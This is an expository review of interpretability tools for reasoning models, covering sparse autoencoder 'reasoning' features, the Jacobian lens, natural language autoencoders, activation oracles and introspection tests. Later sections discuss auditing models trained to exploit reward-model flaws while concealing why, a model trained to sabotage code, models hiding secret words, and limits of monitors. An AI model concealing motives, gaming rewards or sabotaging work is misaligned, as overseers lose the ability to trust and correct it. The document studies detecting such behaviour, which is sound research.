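The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which keeps the number of active features small. Without the factor |d(i)|, training could make this penalty negligible by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers label a feature after training by looking at the passages that activate it most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common automated version of this method. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of these passages and writes a short description. A second copy gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which ones do. The label's score is the share of correct guesses. A high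 score means the description predicts when the feature is active, but a quite different description might predict it equally well.

### Features that are active around "wait"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Their autoencoder has 65,536 features, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. On average, 85 features are active at a token, and together they account for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

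The researchers compared R1's solutions to maths problems with reference solutions and chose ten words that R1 uses far more often. AIRI, the Moscow institute behind the work, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of such words. The researchers then ranked features by a measure they call ReasonScore:

ReasonScore(i) = r(i) · H(i)^α − n(i)

r(i) is feature i's share of all feature activity near a reasoning word, from two tokens before it to three after, and n(i) is its share everywhere else. H(i) is the entropy of the feature's activity across the ten words, scaled so that it is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten and 0 if it responds to only one. The researchers set α to 0.7. A feature that responds equally to two of the words has an H of 0.30, which reduces the first term of its score to 43% of its full value. A feature that responds only to "wait" has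 an H of 0, so it can't score above zero.

They examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to fit uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified each of the 46 while the model worked on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. The researchers tested the best nine features, and one that shortened the chain of thought, on two more benchmarks. The table gives majority-vote accuracy over four attempts for some of these features, with average length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

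| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2% and chains of thought that are 20.5% longer, but these figures come from two different features. Feature 4395 gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 with chains about 5% longer, while feature 16778 made the chains 20.5% longer and gained 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME but shortened the chains on all three benchmarks.

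AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct answers. The MATH-500 gains are probably inflated because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the features. Still, at least six of the ten features improved all three scores, and two of the benchmarks were not used to pick them. This suggests a real effect, although all the features were compared with the same baseline, and if that baseline scored low by chance, they would all look good.

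### Do base models lack these features?

Galichin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text. They then continued its training with reasoning text, with the reasoning model's activations, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). None of the 46 features was present before the further training, and only 4% appeared when the base model processed reasoning text. When the reasoning model processed reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. The researchers conclude that these features emerge only after reasoning training.

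But none of the 46 features appeared with the reasoning model and ordinary text either. They came from that model, so a feature can be missing from the dictionary even when the model has it. The test with the base model and reasoning text is more informative, but even the last stage of the procedure missed at least 40% of the features.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for the same reasoning model. The study used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for two models, here the reasoning model and its base. Many of the features that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait" were shared by both models, though the paper warns that the method is imperfect at separating shared from unshared features. This fits the earlier finding that base models already contain directions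 for backtracking.

There is less evidence about DeepSeek-R1 itself. In 2025, Goodfire trained the first public sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter model. Its paper *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for backtracking, among others. Amplifying a "division" feature changed the operation R1 used when it had to multiply 1024 by 2. Steering failed if it began at the first token of the chain of thought and worked only after an opening phrase like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". R1 may treat this phrase as part of the prompt because its chains nearly always begin that way. Amplifying some features too strongly brought back R1's original behaviour, and the output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hasn't studied either effect systematically, but both make a failed steering experiment hard to interpret, since the steering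 may have started too early or been too strong.

### Why sparsity might favour surface cues

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the charge for active features pushes autoencoders towards words and away from reasoning. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a v + b g

Here v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions. In this simplified setting, the sparsity penalty lowers every feature strength by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than λ/2.

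Suppose the cue and the variation are equally strong overall (a = b = 1), the variation is spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. Each of those 100 directions has a typical strength of 0.1, so about 95 of them drop to zero. The autoencoder keeps roughly 1% of the variation, measured by squared length.

The argument assumes that the cue is stable and reasoning varies. If a language model had a single direction for "go back and check the last step", that direction would be stable too, and the same arithmetic would favour it. Ma and colleagues offer their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

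### Injecting a few tokens

Ma and colleagues studied six open models. Only one is a reasoning model, the same 8-billion-parameter imitator of R1, for which they used Galichin and colleagues' own autoencoder. For each feature, they compared its peak activation on short passages of reasoning with its peak on general web text:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on web text) / standard deviation

They took the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most, usually three, into 64-token passages of web text. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and recorded the largest rise in activation, also measured as d.

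In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a d of at least 0.2. For the reasoning model, the figures were 77% and 59% on the two datasets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so it is only weak evidence that a feature doesn't stand for reasoning. A "wait" is some evidence that a writer is about to reconsider, so a feature for reconsidering might well respond to it a little. Between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, with a d of at least 0.8, which is harder to explain this way. For the reasoning model, the figures were 46% and 25%.

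### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For the features that didn't respond to injected tokens, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed a pattern that might explain what activated each feature. It then wrote passages without reasoning that fitted the pattern, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that they no longer fitted it. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5%. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

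None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them, for example, responds to a style of writing. It was active on a chain of thought about user interfaces and on a passage about "comprehensively" stocking a break room with coffee, but not on a subtraction problem once Gemini had removed the words "I" and "first".

Other examples are less convincing. A feature for planning in the first person failed partly because it responded to someone working out which car tyre needs air, which is practical reasoning. For another feature, the original passage considered where ethical problems with AI might arise, but the paraphrase just stated that the risks are greatest in data collection. This removed the deliberation, so even a genuine reasoning feature should have been inactive. The test is also hard to judge because every feature failed it. Running it on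 a feature with a less disputed meaning, such as one for French text, would show whether any feature can pass.

Even so, the injection results and the better counterexamples make labels like "reflection" hard to defend for most of these features. Ma and colleagues selected features by d, so they may have missed many of the 46 from the ReasonScore study. But Galichin and colleagues chose those 46 because they were active near particular words, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

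### Can a feature for a word change the reasoning?

The steering results could be correct even if the labels are wrong. If amplifying a feature makes the model write "wait" more often, the model will then continue as text usually does after that word, by checking a step or trying another approach. The feature doesn't have to represent doubt for this to happen. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work that raised scores on reasoning benchmarks only by manipulating the text during generation.

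Troitskii and colleagues amplified four of their features during the first 100 tokens of the model's answers to 100 maths problems. All four made the answers longer, by 21% to 45%. Three of the features normally lower the probability of "wait", and amplifying each of them left accuracy between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without amplification. The fourth, which normally raises that probability, lengthened the answers most and cut accuracy to 61%. In one sample answer with the fourth feature amplified, the model rambled about half-remembered facts.

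*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports a similar split between reflective language and reasoning quality when features are suppressed instead. Without its three most active features, another R1 imitator reasoned worse and wrote more, with extra reflective phrases and a lot of repetition.

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test in which they amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, a non-reasoning model. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature, though their abstract describes the changes as minimal. Guessing would give about 25%, so the 13.6% result suggests that the intervention broke the model's output, and it provides little evidence of what the feature represents.

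A better experiment would amplify a feature while preventing the model from writing any of the ten words, and compare this with inserting the words at the same rate without amplifying the feature. If the model still rechecked its work when it couldn't write "wait", the feature would affect more than word choice. An evaluator still wouldn't know how to interpret the feature when nobody amplifies it. If it is active only when the model writes "wait", it gives the evaluator almost no information beyond what a text search for the word would, and Boppana and colleagues found that the word is weak evidence of a change of mind.

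### Competition from simple probes

An evaluator who already knows what to look for can train an ordinary probe on labelled examples. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that simple probes beat sparse autoencoder features on a practical detection task. Korznikov and colleagues list this result as one of several in which the features underperformed in applications.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder features with simpler methods. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that the feature-based probes "do not consistently beat baselines", even in difficult conditions. The features at first seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers don't rule out that the features are useful for other tasks.

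A probe has some advantages over a sparse autoencoder. It learns from labels which information matters, and it can use the whole activation. An autoencoder discards part of the activation before anyone has chosen a task. Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder leaves about 16% of the variance unexplained, and that part could contain the information an evaluator needs.

Autoencoders can turn up a feature for a motive that nobody suspected, whereas the probes for hints required examples of hints. This only helps if the features correspond to what the model represents. Korznikov and colleagues, who include five of the seven researchers behind ReasonScore, tested that on artificial data. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than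 others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. In a safety evaluation, an autoencoder would therefore probably miss a rarely active motive, so the absence of a feature for one is very weak evidence that the model has no such motive.

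The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while forcing every feature's direction to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on the usual tests. Their feature labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and their features worked just as well for editing facts, such as which country Paris is in. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that training has found one of the model's own concepts.

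The restricted features could still learn a great deal, so these results don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, and suggest that any new type of autoencoder should have to beat these partly random versions by a clear margin.

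## Can activations be translated into words?

Researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's features themselves, but other methods turn an activation into words directly. A lens gives a ranked list of tokens, a natural language autoencoder produces a few paragraphs, and some researchers ask a model what an activation contains.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Li and colleagues used to look for early answers, reads every activation as if it came from the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers. Earlier layers encode information along different directions, and the lens's output for them is often unintelligible.

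Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation h at layer ℓ and token t. The outputs are the numbers in the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, average this table over pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts:

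J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own final step:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for every token, and softmax uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same formula without J(ℓ). Both rank the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top few entries.

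The averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular prompt. When the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely, because the answer is a number. In most other texts, it would make the word "spider" more likely. Averaging over a thousand prompts mostly keeps the general effect, so the readout lists words that the activation tends to make the model write sooner or later.

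### Reading the steps of silent reasoning

The lens is most useful for reasoning that fits into one forward pass, where there is no chain of thought to read. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completed correctly with 49. In the readouts, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths where the intermediate results mattered.

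The researchers swapped concepts in the activations to test more widely whether the model uses them to reach its answer. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the word appears in the readout at middle layers. They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fits the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

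Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. The "spider" direction might contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would just change the answer directly, but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of this reasoning passes through the part of the activation that the lens can read. Without using the lens, they built a direction for each unspoken middle term by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. The readable part accounted for only 10% to 15% of this direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder produced the expected answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the readable part from changing in response. These results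 are strong evidence for questions whose middle term is a single word like "spider" or "China", but much weaker evidence for reasoning that has no single-word middle term.

### What a word in the readout does and doesn't establish

As with a probe, finding a word in the readout doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in all of these tasks. A word can also appear in the readout just because the prompt mentions it. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared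 more often than when they gave no instruction.

An evaluator who sees "fraud" in a readout therefore has to follow it up with a swap or an ablation. The readout is still useful, as a case in Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows. The model in this case had been trained to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of its responses to ordinary coding requests, its readout contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's readout contained no such words.

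The lens misses a lot. It has one direction per token, so it can't directly represent a concept that needs several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readouts to longer phrases by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they just show the next token. The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance. When the researchers removed the strongest contents of this part, Claude lost almost all its ability to do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. This suggests that much of its competent behaviour doesn't depend on anything the lens can read.

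### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to write the description instead. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and has to produce the original activation h. Training minimises the average of

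|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to h.

This objective doesn't require the description to be in English. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved, because the two copies had in effect developed a private code. The researchers now first show Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They train both copies on these guesses before starting reinforcement learning. After this first stage, the NLAs explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished versions explain 60% to 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French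 lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the finished versions probably don't rely much on a private code.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme Claude then used. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the results. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

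In a second experiment, a formula in the prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the mouse experiment that the description had captured something Claude was using, because the edit contained no odd number for Claude to copy. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

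### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate in recipes because it has learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. It had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, then trained to act on 47 of them while concealing the reason. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the target and use tools. To succeed, it had to go beyond finding the target's odd habits and establish in its report that the target knew they exploited known flaws in reward models.

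In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors that had no access to the target's training data succeeded in less than 3% of attempts without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. With one, they succeeded in 12% to 15%, so they still failed most of the time. NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect an odd habit it had noticed to the underlying motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. When the auditor could search only the text from the target's first training stage, it often found the invented documents there almost immediately, and the NLA brought no benefit.

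The verbaliser in this experiment started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Its phrase "known reward model biases" could have come from either the activation or that knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the success as NLA training drawing out knowledge already in the target. The origin of the phrase hardly matters for finding the root cause, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the target was representing the flaws while it wrote a particular recipe. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two sources, since any mention of the study would then have to come from the verbaliser.

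### Is the description true?

NLA descriptions contain invented details. One description of the carrot couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean royal history, named a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes. They could check only claims about the text, because they had nothing to compare with claims about what the model was thinking.

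*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a false description can still lead back to the right activation, because reconstruction only requires enough information to identify the activation, much as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. If the verbaliser tends to mention one particular king whenever a text concerns his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to associate his name with the dynasty, so the name helps reconstruction even when the king isn't in the text. The deletion experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fit this. On average, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction most, but removing a false claim related to the topic did more harm than removing an unrelated false one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was false.

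*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. A description with a good overall score can also contain a bad claim, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim separately.

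In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and periodically tested them on tasks with known answers. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which method the model had used for a maths problem and the period in which a piece of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that information useful for reconstruction displaced information useful to an auditor.

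One of their tests resembles the hint experiments. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then a 31st with a wrong option marked. If the model got that one wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark was responsible. Neither longer training nor any of the researchers' improvements to the method raised the score beyond its early level. The researchers think activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, every method that reads activations would be limited, and rerunning the question without the mark would be the better test.

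Rewarding accuracy directly helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones for a final 50 rounds of training, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can also reward only claims it can check against the text, so claims about the studied model's reasoning improve only if the accuracy carries over to them.

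This is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for support from other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that. An attribution graph, which doesn't involve the NLA, also showed features for a number ending in 91 that were active while Claude was still reading the problem. These features influenced the answer more strongly than the calculator's output did.

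Checking every description like this is slow, and producing the descriptions takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. At about 500 tokens per activation, a complete reading of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of description, and the researchers consider it impractical to read longer transcripts in full. A long chain of thought can easily exceed 10,000 tokens. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text saves work, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it dilutes information present at only one or two tokens.

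### Putting questions to an activation

An evaluator often has a specific question, and an NLA's description may not address it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

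h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracle learned three tasks from about a million examples: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), and predicting the words before or after the activations. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then tested the oracle on models that keep secrets. Each of 20 "Taboo" models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that only converse with the model were harder to beat, and the oracle matched or exceeded them on two of the three kinds of secret. The most effective of these methods starts the user's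 message with something like "The secret is..." and lets the model finish it.

The Taboo test avoids a problem that affects much of the other evidence for oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, in which case it does indirectly what a chain-of-thought monitor does. Reconstructing the prompt doesn't help in the Taboo test because the secret words occur only in the models' weights. However, teaching a model one narrow secret may leave a trace that is unusually easy to read, which is why 90% of the Taboo models' training data was ordinary conversation. The same concern applies to the sabotaging model whose readout contained "fraud".

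The question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a fairly minimal recipe and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if its description mentions deception, even wrongly, the mention was not prompted by a question.

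When a model has been retrained, the difference between its new and old activations may be easier to interpret than either alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the activation differences between Taboo models and their originals, and recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

### Asking the model itself

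If models could report on their own activations, evaluators wouldn't need these tools. They can't assume that the reports would be honest, but researchers can test whether models are able to make them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the standard test, concept injection, in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers add the direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, then ask whether the model notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Because they chose the concept, they can check the model's answer.

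According to *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), Lindsey's best model both noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald later tested 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B noticed up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B 31.7%, and neither reported an injection when there was none. Naming the concept seemed to work differently from noticing it. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread whatever the question is, so the model may name the concept correctly without any introspection.

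The absence of false alarms shows that the models don't say yes out of habit, but the injection might still disturb the model in a way that makes "yes" more likely. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, tests this by also asking unrelated factual questions during the injection, and argues that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. It concludes that the models detect that something is odd, which is a more modest ability than observing their own states. Researchers had also taken models' ability to predict labels derived from their own activations as evidence of introspection, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

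Gurnee and colleagues offer some counterevidence. When they injected the lens direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, Claude named lightning when it had to identify the thought, but not earlier in its reply. A general tendency to mention lightning doesn't easily explain this. They also split concept directions into the part the lens can read and the rest, and injecting the rest rarely led to a correct report.

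*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that companies with stronger closed models now have to show that theirs are different. Even the favourable results concern strong artificial disturbances in models that were told to look for them, so they give an evaluator little reason to trust a model's account of why it chose option B.

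### If the motive doesn't appear in the words

In the line-break experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude used information that the lens missed. It was continuing a text with lines of fixed width, so it had to track roughly how many characters each line contained. It broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 tokens in the same kind of passage. A motive that had become a well-practised habit, like tracking line width, could shape every answer without appearing in the readout.

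What an NLA reveals depends heavily on which layer and which tokens it reads. The NLA that exposed the motive of the chocolate-loving model read a layer just before the middle. NLAs trained two thirds of the way up mentioned some of the model's specific habits but never the reward models behind them. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions of the Taboo models contained the secret word far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else. In one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per response, and the NLA revealed the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model's own writing did. A verbaliser may also be unable to express some information, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, although simpler tools might still detect it.

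The auditing benchmark suggests that a negative result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a hidden motive or not. The audit finds a motive 15% of the time when there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive falls from 50% to 46%. Repeating the audit would help if each attempt were independent, but an NLA that reads the wrong layer will miss the motive every time.

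## Can internal signals grade the quality of reasoning?

A model with no hidden motive can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning. It may remember the answer from training, or follow a rule that works only on questions of a familiar form. Pan and colleagues describe an arithmetic study in which models treated every operation as if order didn't matter. The models did well on problems that followed a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Memorised answers may also be common. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), more than half of QNLI, a standard language benchmark, appears in popular training corpora.

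Both works therefore recommend that evaluators examine the process as well as the score. Pan and colleagues propose metrics that check for "necessary internal computational signatures". Their example is the bridge entity, the middle term of a two-step question.

### Looking for the middle term

In the question "Who is the mother of the singer of *Thriller*?", the bridge entity is Michael Jackson. An examiner would first ask for the two facts separately to check that the model knows both. The examiner would then ask the combined question, tell the model to answer immediately, and read the activations layer by layer, for example with the Jacobian lens. If the model takes two steps, Jackson's name should appear in the intermediate layers before his mother's does. Swapping Jackson's name for another singer's in those layers should change the answer to that singer's mother. After 100 such questions,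 the examiner might report that the model got 80 right and that the bridge entity appeared in 50 of those 80.

The other 30 are hard to interpret. If asked which continent contains the country whose capital is Nairobi, a model could first identify the country as Kenya, but it could also simply know that Nairobi is in Africa, which wouldn't be bad reasoning. The 50 successes are also ambiguous, because a model can follow the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas and Austin.

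For reasoning models, the test is useful only for steps they don't write down. Such a model would normally write "the singer is Michael Jackson" in its chain of thought, so finding the name in later activations would show little more than that the model has processed its own text. The examiner also has to know the intermediate answer in advance, which is easy for trivia but not for a research problem.

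*Beyond Accuracy* proposes checking whether a model uses the correct algorithm, which raises the same difficulty more generally. To multiply 48 by 25, one can divide 48 by 4 and add two zeros, or take 50 times 25 and subtract 50. Pan and colleagues also report that language models do arithmetic with many simple heuristics instead of one procedure. Such a model would fail a test for the schoolbook method even if its mix of heuristics always gave the right answer.

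### How much of the model is at work?

Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, propose a metric that doesn't require knowing the right steps. In its simplest form, it is

U = (neurons active on the task) / (all neurons)

One metric rests on the idea that a capable model should score higher while activating fewer neurons, or fewer features if those are measured instead. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to models that use only some of their weights for each token. It counts a neuron as active if its contribution to at least one token of the response is among the top 1% in its layer. A one-token answer therefore always activates 1% of the neurons, while a long answer can activate many more because different tokens may draw on different neurons. Comparing a reasoning model with a terse one would thus partly compare the lengths of their answers. A more basic problem is that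 the metric can't by itself separate recall from efficient reasoning, because a memorised answer also combines a high score with few active neurons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for internal signals that distinguish recall from reasoning. They scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, but recorded activations on all 24 in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed two measures in each layer at the last token of each question. Activation sparsity is the share of values in the residual stream between −0.01 and 0.01. Attention entropy, averaged over the heads, measures how widely the last token's attention is spread across the tokens of the question. It is 0 if one token gets all the attention.

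Sparsity in the lowest layers varied across benchmarks but didn't differ significantly between recall and reasoning. When Wang and colleagues added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the new ranking of benchmarks by sparsity had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. The measure apparently depends a lot on how a question ends, and they draw no conclusion about reasoning from it.

Attention entropy was more informative about whether an answer was right. The researchers measured it at 101 evenly spaced points in each of Qwen's responses to questions from science, mathematics and logic benchmarks. On all three benchmarks, entropy fluctuated more in wrong answers. Response length could explain some of this difference. The maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, so it rises from 4.6 at 100 tokens to 6.9 at 1,000, and entropy can vary more in a longer response.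 If the model writes more on harder questions, the signal would reflect the difficulty of the question rather than a fault in the reasoning.

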